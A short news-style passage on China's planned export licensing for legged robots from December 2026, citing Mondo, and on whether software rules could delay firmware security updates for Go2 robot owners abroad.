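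From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for some legged robots, such as those that weigh at least 80 kg or move faster than 20 km/h, according to Mondo's *Kina uvodi strogu kontrolu izvoza robota u inostranstvo*. The Go2 weighs far less than 80 kg, but Mondo reports that the rules on training and control software apply to all legged robots. If those rules also cover firmware updates, owners outside China could have to wait for an export licence before they receive a security fix.
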